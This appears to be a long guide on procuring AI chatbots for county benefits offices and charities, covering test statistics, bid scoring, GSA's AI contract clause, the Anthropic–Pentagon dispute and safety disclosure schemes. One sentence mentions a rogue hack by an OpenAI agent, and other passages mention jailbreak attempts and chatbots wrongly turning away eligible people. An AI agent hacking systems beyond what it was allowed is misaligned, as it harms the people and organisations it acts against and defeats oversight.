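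If the office asks both chatbots the same 290 questions, it might find three that only the first got wrong and 14 that only the second got wrong. If the chatbots were equally good, either one would be equally likely to be the one that erred on each of those 17 questions. A split at least as uneven as 14 to three, in either direction, would then occur only about 1% of the time, so the first chatbot is very probably better on this kind of question.

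All these numbers assume that each question is a separate case, so ten rewordings of one question about housing benefit don't count as ten. They also assume a comparison between two vendors. An office that compares five vendors makes ten such comparisons, so it is much more likely to find a difference that is due to chance. It could instead drop every bidder that misses the limit, choose the cheapest two of the rest, and run a new test on those two.

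### Pilots and shared test sites

Testing will probably require staff time more than anything else. If marking an answer takes two minutes, marking three vendors' answers to 400 questions takes 40 hours, and writing the questions takes additional time. A county can probably spare a caseworker for a week to choose a system that will advise thousands of people.

Even a food bank with four staff could ask two AI pantry-finders 60 questions each and mark the answers in four hours. A product that sends one person in five to the wrong place would fail about 12 of the questions. A product that passes all 60 could still be wrong up to about 5% of the time, so the food bank should keep checking its answers after launch.

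GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI) advises agencies to try products in a test environment or pilot before a large purchase, starting with a small group of users. A pilot can show whether residents understand the answers or give up halfway, which a question set can't. But it also exposes real people to mistakes, so it should come after the question-set test. The benefits office could begin by showing the chatbot's answers only to caseworkers, who would correct them before replying to residents and so produce more test results without extra work.

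The Energy Department seems to have started using Grok before it finished testing it. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, points out that the department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, while its inventory listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". Branch works for Public Citizen, which campaigns against federal use of Grok, but the inventory entry comes from the department itself.

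Few cities and charities publish their pilot results, so each new buyer has to start again. The nearest useful example is GOV.UK Chat, for which the Government Digital Service published accuracy figures, the share of questions the chatbot answers and the number of jailbreak attempts in its pilots. A county could copy that format on a single page. Whitman also argued for openness about USAi in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026): "we owe the public some transparency". GSA (2026) lists its evaluation of the trial as complete and the results as "coming soon".

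Shared test sites save buyers some duplicate work. More than 25 federal agencies were using USAi by June 2026, MeriTalk reported, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year. Agencies on the platform can see GSA's evaluations, which aren't public. USAi was free at first, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage charges.

GSA can test a model such as Claude or Grok once for every agency that uses USAi, but it can't test a benefits chatbot that an agency hasn't built yet. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), a GSA official said GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". This is true only of part of the job because, according to USAi's documentation, a team that builds its own application on the platform's models is fully responsible for security and safety.

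UN aid agencies have a similar option in the UN International Computing Centre's AI Hub, which recently began offering them hosting and a sandbox for safe testing, according to Coppi. Staff still have to supply the test questions and grade the answers. Most aid organisations may be unable to manage independent hosting and development, especially after recent funding cuts.

USAi is for federal agencies and the UN hub is for UN agencies, so neither directly helps a county or a local charity. In March 2026, NIST's AI centre agreed to help GSA develop evaluation methods, including guidelines for assessing a system before launch (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). If the two agencies publish the guidelines, a county or charity could use them without access to USAi.

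Counties can already share the work of testing. Many benefit rules are the same across a state, so five counties could each write 60 questions and check one another's answers, for a shared set of 300. Each would add a few questions about its own offices and local programs. Only one county would need to run the shared questions on each version of a product, as long as it sent the others the full answers and marks along with the score.

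## Scoring bids and writing safety into the contract

When the caseworkers have finished marking, the benefits office will have a count of mistakes for each chatbot, a folder of documents and a price. It can turn a piece of safety evidence into a minimum requirement, which a bid must meet to be considered, or into a criterion that earns points, or it can deal with the matter in the contract instead. The office has to choose before it publishes the tender, because vendors need to know the rules and a panel that has already seen the results will be tempted to pick the rule that suits its favourite.

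### Points and minimum scores

Suppose the office scores two bids out of 10 on four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 6 | 9 |
| Function | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| Security | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 100 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

B wins even though the panel thinks its safety is poor. A's six-point lead on safety adds 0.6 to its total, while B's three-point lead on price adds 1.2. At these weights, even a 10 for safety against a zero would add only one point, which a price lead of 2.5 points would cancel out. A 10% weight for safety therefore changes the winner only when prices are close.

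The office could move weight from price to safety. A's lead on safety is twice B's lead on price, so A and B tie when safety has half the weight of price. Price and safety share 50 points, so A wins if safety gets more than about 17. If the office takes the extra weight from function instead, price keeps its 40 points and A wins if safety gets more than 20.

Most managers will find it easier to say how much they would pay for safety than whether it deserves 10 points or 17. A common way to score price is to divide the lowest bid by each vendor's price and multiply by 10. If the lowest bid was $90,000, from a third vendor, then B's price score of 9 means it bid $100,000, and A's 6 means it bid $150,000. With safety at its original weight of 10 points, A would tie with B by cutting its price to $120,000, so the office would pay at most $20,000 more for a chatbot that scores 9 on safety than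 for one that scores 3. A manager who finds that too low should raise the weight before the bids arrive.

That price formula also lets one vendor's withdrawal change how the others rank. With safety at 17.5 points and price at 32.5, A narrowly wins. If the $90,000 bidder then withdraws, B becomes the cheapest and scores 10 on price, while A's price score rises only to 6.7. B now wins, although neither vendor has changed its bid. Scoring prices against a fixed budget avoids this.

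A minimum safety score of 5 would exclude B at any price. A minimum makes sense when a lower price can't make up for a failure. For example, a household that wrongly believes it doesn't qualify doesn't benefit from the county's savings. A minimum is also easy for a non-expert to apply and explain.

A minimum score of 5 eliminates a vendor that scores 4.9, and panel members who know this may raise a favourite's score to 5. A limit based on the office's own test, such as at most three wrong refusals in 300 cases, is harder to manipulate. Chance still affects the result, since a chatbot that wrongly turns away only 0.5% of eligible people would fail that test about one time in 15. A minimum also gives vendors no reason to exceed it, and if every bidder fails, the office has to be willing to buy nothing.

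Most buyers would do best to use both minimum requirements and points. The benefits office could make its limits on wrong refusals and data retention minimum requirements, then give points for each percentage point of correct answers above 80%. The office's right to test new versions belongs in the contract, because it matters only after the award.

Minimum requirements can shut out small vendors if they include an outside audit or a security certificate, which cost money that a large company has already spent. A test that the office runs itself requires little from the vendor beyond a login. The office can be strict about results and more flexible about paperwork. For instance, it can accept a written account of who can open residents' records from a firm that has no certificate, but it should still reject a firm that can't say who receives those records.

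Small firms find it harder to get into large purchasing schemes. In *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, Konkel (2026) reported in October that GSA had signed the contract with a Maryland firm whose name is easily confused with USAi, GSA's test site. By then, GSA had been dealing directly with the largest AI developers for over a year through OneGov, its programme of government-wide software deals. GSA may simply have started with the products that most agencies wanted.

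### GSA's contract clause

After the award, the office has only the rights it wrote into the contract, as FEMA learned when it couldn't make a vendor test its planning tool. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 contains some of the most detailed AI terms a smaller buyer could copy. It took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that an agency makes ahead of formal rulemaking. GSA (2026) requires its buying staff to follow such text in place of the codified regulation. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes the rulemaking, as Will explains, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

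The clause covers purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not a contractor's internal use of AI. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking "I agree", according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

An agency may run its own automated tests on the product for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this right applies to the system as deployed and configured for the agency's users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools.

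The agency can suspend use at any time. If the benefits office had the same right and found that its chatbot was misquoting a new rule, it could switch the chatbot off without proving a breach of contract. A buyer that copies this term should also state in the contract whether its payments stop during a suspension.

When a contractor identifies a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, it has seven calendar days to report it. This protection is limited, because residents could get worse advice for months if the contractor doesn't notice the change. The report must at least describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found.

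When a model is due for replacement, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. A contractor that doesn't control the model only has to pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

In a current example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took its full five business days would have left an agency about 54 days to test the replacement. OpenAI had also scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November, so a buyer that relied on that tool would have had to rebuild its test too. An office that keeps its questions and marks in an ordinary spreadsheet avoids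 this problem.

If an agency terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system up to 25% of the affected order, or $25,000 on an order of $100,000. That money doesn't compensate a family that lost three months of benefits because of a wrong answer, so a buyer worried about such harm needs a separate term.

When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data, including copies, backups and anything it built from them, and document the deletion. For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, with the caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

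### What changed between drafts, and who objected

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and required much more. GSA published a revision in June and the final text at the end of September.

| Subject | March draft | What GSA changed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Withdrew the sweeping licence in June |
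| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Mostly dropped the phrase; the final text asks for reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Moved to risk-based screening in June, then eased the rules for fully open models |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Added a cap in June; the final text sets it at 25% of the order |
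| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for their compliance | Terms pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |

Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the June draft protected trade secrets and required the agency to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause.

The main industry objection was about control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does. Palantir also argued that GSA lacked the authority to make the rule and asked the agency to withdraw it entirely. Nvidia worried instead that duties would fall on publishers of free models who never see government data and have no contract with the government.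 It argued that obligations should follow the data, and the final text largely takes this approach.

Palantir is right that a reseller can't stop a developer from retiring a model or changing how it behaves. But the agency usually has a contract only with the reseller, so if the reseller isn't responsible, nobody is. GSA's compromise is to ask the reseller for prompt notice and real effort instead of a guarantee. That seems fair for events the reseller can't control, but too lenient for instructions and filters it wrote itself.

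The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, also asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens (PSC 2026). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but thought parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

Civil liberties groups worried more about how officials would use the clause. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that agencies can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean almost anything. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final version a significant improvement, but thinks an official could still use the accuracy language to put political pressure on a vendor. A county can avoid this problem by naming what it will test for, such as wrong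 statements about eligibility.

### Terms for cities and charities

Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the clause's structure without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. For the benefits office and a food bank, that might mean the following:

| Subject | Federal agency under the clause | County negotiating a contract | Charity on standard online terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its own tests on the live system | The right to rerun its questions on the live product | Rerun its questions through its own account |
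| Harmful changes | A report within seven days of the vendor identifying them | The same, plus no new model until the county has tested it | Repeat a short test every month |
| Model retirement | 15 or 30 days of side-by-side access, with reasonable efforts | 30 days, and a copy of the developer's notice | Watch the developer's public list of retirement dates |
| Stopping | At any time | At any time, with payments paused | Pay monthly and cancel |
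| Leaving | Deletion, with a written record | The same, plus an export in a common file format | Keep its own copy of everything it uploads |
| Conflict with the vendor's terms | The clause wins | The county's contract wins, if it says so | The vendor's terms apply |

The county won't get every term in its column. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often refused to change their terms. A large developer has little reason to negotiate over one county's chatbot, though a small vendor that wants the contract has more. If the county can get only one term, it should probably choose the right to stop and leave without further payment, because that right is useful even if the vendor never reports a change.

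A buyer has most of its bargaining power before it signs. The law firm Bradley (2026) made the same point to contractors about GSA's earlier draft, which gave them 60 days to accept new terms and let them negotiate only before accepting. A county that joins another government's contract usually does so after the terms have been negotiated, although it may be able to add terms to its own order. A county that orders ChatGPT under OpenAI's agreement with GSA should ask in writing whether GSA's AI terms also cover local governments.

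A food bank that subscribes online can't negotiate, so it has to protect itself by depending on the product as little as possible. A monthly plan costs slightly more than an annual one but lets the food bank leave within weeks. The food bank should also save a dated copy of the terms it accepted, because vendors can usually change them.

Charities can gain some bargaining power by buying together. Thirty food banks that each pay $200 a month together spend $72,000 a year, enough for a small vendor to discuss change notices and a shared test. That sum would matter little to a major developer, so a joint purchase works better for a product built for food banks than for a general office assistant. But someone has to run the purchase, and a fault in the chosen pantry-finder would reach all thirty food banks at once. The group should therefore let each member leave separately.

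Exit terms help little if the product disappears overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic said the order forced it to take both down immediately for all users, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 didn't return until 30 June. Few organisations can have depended on the models, which had been out for only days, but the same order against an older model would have stopped many services, and a 30-day notice period would have made no difference. Organisations need a fallback for this. A benefits office needs a phone line that staff can reopen the same day, and a food bank needs a printed list of pantries. A vendor that has already tested its product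 on a second developer's model offers better protection.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A buyer can also count a vendor's own safety rules against it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

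Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

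The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a product whose maker might restrict its use. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's power to alter the model and its safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The company also argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

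The Pentagon had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California struck down the label issued under one law. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label issued under the other law by two votes to one. The majority read that law more broadly, so that a company can pose a risk without any bad motive. It found that Anthropic posed such a risk because the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version.

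The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for its opinions. On that account, "any lawful use" was a minimum requirement, which any buyer may set. But a buyer that rejects a bid normally just goes elsewhere. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the "supply chain risk" label also bars other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for sabotage and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

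The exclusion stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

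Other public buyers have done the opposite. California announced a partnership with Anthropic in June (Chakraborty, 2026, *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*). In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic and now offers federal agencies 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

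Some restrictions in a developer's use policy could affect a benefits office. For example, the office may later want the chatbot's model to flag suspicious claims, and the developer might forbid this or require a person to review each case. The vendor can't waive the developer's rules. The office should therefore list the uses it expects over the life of the contract and have each bidder confirm in writing that the developer allows them. If a bidder doesn't, the office can still choose another, which is much easier than removing a chatbot that residents already use.

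## Standard safety disclosures that buyers could use

The benefits office has spent much of its time making vendors' differing documents comparable. If every vendor reported the same facts in the same way, the office could skip most of that work. Regulators, aid organisations and certification companies have designed standard disclosures, though mostly for other readers.

A standard disclosure would help a non-expert buyer if it passed five tests:

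- Every vendor answers the same questions.
- Every vendor measures the answers in the same way.
- Someone other than the vendor checks them.
- The vendor updates them when the product changes.
- A person without technical training can understand them.

Common measurements are the hardest to arrange, because somebody has to choose the test, pay for it and keep it secret.

### What the law makes developers disclose

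The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form for this, which developers that sign the voluntary code can fill in. They must update the information when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years. Tick boxes beside each item show who it is meant for:

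| Item on the form | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and general sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer trained the model, and why it chose that method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

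The authorities get this information only if the AI Office asks for it. The form has no column for customers such as a benefits office, and a vendor that receives information from a developer must respect its confidentiality. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information. A vendor can also ask the developer for anything else it needs to understand the model's limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. A European buyer could ask whether its vendor has made such a request.

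The form doesn't cover error rates or attack success rates, so it would be of little help with safety figures. The code deals with safety testing in a separate chapter for the most powerful models.

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems would help buyers more, since they will require vendors to tell customers how accurate a system was in testing. But the EU has postponed most of those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

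*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes all this counts as the report, so buyers may have to search a very long document for it.

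"Catastrophic" here means certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that wrongly turned away every eligible family in a county wouldn't qualify. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is similarly narrow. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to this year's hack by an OpenAI agent. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will compile anonymised totals, which won't show buyers which developers had the incidents.

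The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but nobody routinely checks these statements. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that because AI changes so quickly, the state should let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence, and verify it. They agree that California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

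New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the legislature amended it to align with California's law. A new state office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office has opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes passing developers' confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators in those states, but a county buyer still wouldn't see the reports.

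### Proposals for standard reports

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to hire an independent auditor each year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the proposal line by line and considers the reports its most practical part, because developers already publish similar documents. But under OpenAI's plan each developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out. Khan would add four things:

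- a fixed list of fields, with the level of detail each needs
- a schedule, such as a report for each model or each year
- a place to file the reports
- someone to settle disputes about what a developer has withheld, with a complete copy going to a regulator in confidence

The first two would directly help anyone comparing developers. The yearly audit would help less, because the auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass. ARI (2026) proposes federal minimum standards for the frameworks, along with independent checks.

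Khan also points out that OpenAI defines safety as the prevention of catastrophes. That definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and harm to consumers, which include most of what worries a benefits office. A draft House bill from the same month also concerns "catastrophic" risks, and would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, there could be a period with neither.

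A proposal aimed at procurement would help the county more. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that states require an AI fact sheet from a vendor before they award or renew a contract. Its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were boilerplate. Requiring a fact sheet at renewal would give the vendor a reason to keep it current. But unless states also specified the measurements, vendors could meet the requirement with the same vague answers that many give on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

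### The SAFE AI Transparency Card

The SAFE AI framework for aid organisations includes a Transparency Card, which the buyer fills in rather than the vendor. CDAC Network designed the card as a running record of one AI system, covering what it is for, who supplies it, what could go wrong, who is responsible and how people can challenge a decision.

The lean version is for internal, low-risk uses and should take less than an hour. One of its six short sections lists six "red line" questions, such as whether the system could exclude a group of people without anyone noticing. If any answer is "yes" or "potentially", the organisation has to move to the full version.

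The full version covers the same six subjects in much more detail. A public pantry-finder, which falls into the framework's top risk tier, would need it. The food bank would have to describe the test data, list accuracy and privacy measures, state the remaining risks and record whether its contract includes a right to audit the vendor. A food bank with four staff would struggle to complete the full version without the vendor's help.

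CDAC Network tells organisations to publish the opening summary before launch, so that people can object before the system affects them. It also tells them to revise the card after a model update, a change of supplier or an incident. A card revised in this way suits AI products better than a form that a vendor fills in once to win a sale.

The card is weaker as a way to compare products. Each organisation chooses its own performance measures, so one food bank might record the share of correct addresses and another the share of satisfied users. One of the framework's aims is to allow comparison across the sector, and CDAC Network plans a shared collection of cards. If food banks agreed on even three measurements, a new buyer could use that collection to see how the same product had performed elsewhere.

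### Certificates and labels

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, an outside auditor checks points such as whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year. A certificate is good evidence of how a vendor would handle a complaint about wrong advice, but not of whether its AI's advice is accurate.

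AIUC-1 is meant to assess the product more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced the standard in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certification combines an audit of the company's controls with technical tests of the agent, which testers repeat at least every quarter. The link to insurance could encourage careful testing, since insurers lose money when a certified agent causes expensive harm. But insurers have less reason to care about losses that don't lead to a claim, such as benefits that a family never applied for.

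Singapore has proposed something closer to a label. In July 2024 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced plans for developers and suppliers of generative AI apps to explain their data, test results and remaining risks. She compared this to the safety information on a box of medicine. The comparison is imperfect because a regulator approves the medicine and its leaflet before they go on sale.

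The country's label for internet-connected devices, such as routers and cameras, is a better model for AI buyers. At the lower two of its four levels, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the requirements. At the upper two, an independent laboratory also tests the device. A shopper can therefore see how much checking was done without understanding the tests.

None of these designs passes all five tests for an AI product:

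| Design | Same questions | Same measurements | Outside check | Kept current | Clear to a non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Yes | No safety results | Regulators can ask for it | Yes | Partly, if the buyer can get it |
| SB 53 transparency report | Broad headings | No | Not routinely | With each new or substantially changed model | Seldom |
| SAFE AI Transparency Card | Yes | No | For the riskiest uses | After any major change | Mostly |
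| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, about management | No | Yes | Yearly audits | Yes, but easy to mistake for a product test |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Tests every quarter | The certificate is, but the test results need explaining |
| Singapore's device label | Yes | Mostly | At the upper two levels | Until the label expires | Yes |

The device label works best, partly because devices are easier to standardise. A weak default password is a problem in any home, but an answer about housing benefit may be right in one county and wrong in the next.

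### Whether labels help people choose

Research on AI labels has looked more at whether people trust them than at whether they lead to better choices. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 others. A label showing that auditors had approved an AI system increased people's trust and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease concerns about privacy more readily than concerns about performance.

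A label that increases trust is useful only if the product deserves that trust. If New York City's chatbot for business owners had carried a certificate, more people might have followed its illegal advice. A study of whether a label helps buyers would have to include a good product and a bad one, and count how many people picked the good one.

In a study of privacy labels, *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) showed 764 people online a company's privacy policy in one of five formats. Three were standardised: a full table, a shorter table and a short text. The others were an ordinary full-length policy and a "layered" one, which puts a summary before the full text. People found information more accurately and quickly with the standardised formats, and liked them better. Because one of those formats was plain text, much of the benefit probably came from putting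 the same facts in the same order rather than from the design.

People don't always act on the facts they find in a disclosure. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) asked 1,371 people about possible entries on a privacy and security label for smart devices. People generally recognised which entries meant more risk, but entries that meant less risk didn't always make them more willing to buy, sometimes because they expected the device to be harder to use. A panel choosing a chatbot could likewise expect one with a high refusal rate to be harder to use, so a disclosure should show refusals and mistakes together.

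The clearest warning comes from checks on privacy labels that companies fill in themselves. In January 2021 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler looked at about two dozen iPhone apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or wrong. According to its label, one game collected no data, but it was sending Facebook and Google information that could identify the phone. Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the same apps' privacy policies. It rated 16 "poor" and 15 "needs improvement", and three more had no completed label. Mozilla didn't test what the apps did, so it could have missed an app whose label and policy were both wrong.

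These results apply only partly to organisations that buy AI. A shopper may glance at a label for a few seconds, while a procurement panel has weeks, must often give reasons for its choice and can send the vendor questions. A panel should therefore benefit more from a detailed disclosure. But panel members also choose for other people, who bear the consequences of a bad decision, and a certificate can protect a manager from blame even if it is unrelated to the product's main risk.

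Of the problems with app labels, inaccuracy is probably the most likely to recur in AI disclosures. An app company that misdescribes its data collection usually has the facts, but a small AI vendor may not know what the model's developer does with customers' conversations. A vendor that has never tested its chatbot in Spanish may sincerely believe it works in Spanish.

An experiment with real buyers would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 100 procurement officers the same two bids, one for a chatbot known to give worse advice, and give half the officers a standard one-page disclosure as well. If 40 of the 50 officers with the disclosure chose the better product, compared with 25 of the 50 without it, the disclosure would clearly be worth having.

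### Objections to a standard disclosure

A single safety score would hide how well a product suits a particular job. Suppose one chatbot answers 98% of benefits questions acceptably and resists 70% of attacks, while another scores 88% and 90%. The second has the higher average, 89 against 84. But an office whose chatbot only repeats public rules should probably choose the first, because a successful attack would reveal nothing private. Disclosures should therefore list the two figures separately and let the buyer weigh them. This makes the disclosure longer, but ten lines is manageable for a panel that can score bids on four criteria.

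If a test's questions never change, vendors can correct their products' answers to those questions and leave the answers to similar ones wrong. A standard can avoid this by keeping the type of question and the marking rule the same but changing the questions each year. Scores from different years are then harder to compare, because one year's questions may be easier, so the tester should also run an unchanged older product on the new questions.

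Whoever writes a test strongly influences its result. Khan warns that a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime. For a test of benefits advice, caseworkers should write the questions, and vendors could comment on the rule for marking answers.

Small vendors have good reason to fear another disclosure form. CDAC Network quotes a 2025 estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough outside assessment, which could exceed what a small firm earns from a county contract. Lawmakers have responded by exempting or helping smaller companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU has extended some relief to companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. But the firm that sells the benefits chatbot is the sort of company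 this relief covers, so the buyer gets the least information about the part of the product that the vendor built.

A better way to help small vendors is to reduce their paperwork. A firm that answers questionnaires from 20 counties would save time if all 20 accepted the same form. Buyers could also share the cost of checking. If 30 counties used the same product, a £120,000 assessment would cost each of them £4,000, although each would still have to test the product on its own local rules. For buyers that cannot afford even that, CDAC Network suggests combining the vendor's evidence with a sample test by the buyer and a review by another agency.

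The most serious objection is that disclosure rewards confident wording if nobody checks the answers. Suppose an honest vendor writes that its chatbot got 18 of 400 questions wrong, and a rival that has tested nothing writes "industry-leading accuracy". If the panel gives both full marks for answering, the honest vendor would have been better off leaving out its error count.

If a buyer asks for counts instead of descriptions, the vendor has to report a number, admit that it did no test, or lie. Lying becomes riskier if a named manager signs the form, the contract makes a false entry grounds for termination, and the buyer can ask for the transcripts. To check the results, the buyer could rerun just 50 of the vendor's questions, chosen at random. If the vendor claimed 95% accuracy and the chatbot got only 35 of the 50 right, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

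### A one-page disclosure, as an illustration

The example form below is invented, as are the vendor (Tallow Street Software), its product, the model and all the figures. The right-hand column shows which real scheme could supply all or part of each entry.

| Field | Invented vendor's entry | Where the information could come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and model | ClaimPath 3.2, built on Heron 4, version of 14 September 2026 | SAFE AI card; EU form for the model |
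| 2. Purpose and limits | Explains county benefits. Doesn't decide claims or open case files. | FactSheet; SAFE AI card |
| 3. Eligible people wrongly told that they don't qualify | 2 of 300 (0.7%; 95% interval 0.1% to 2.4%) | No existing scheme; a shared test by counties |
| 4. All answers in the same test | Of 400: 344 correct, 38 declined, 18 wrong | No existing scheme; a shared test by counties |
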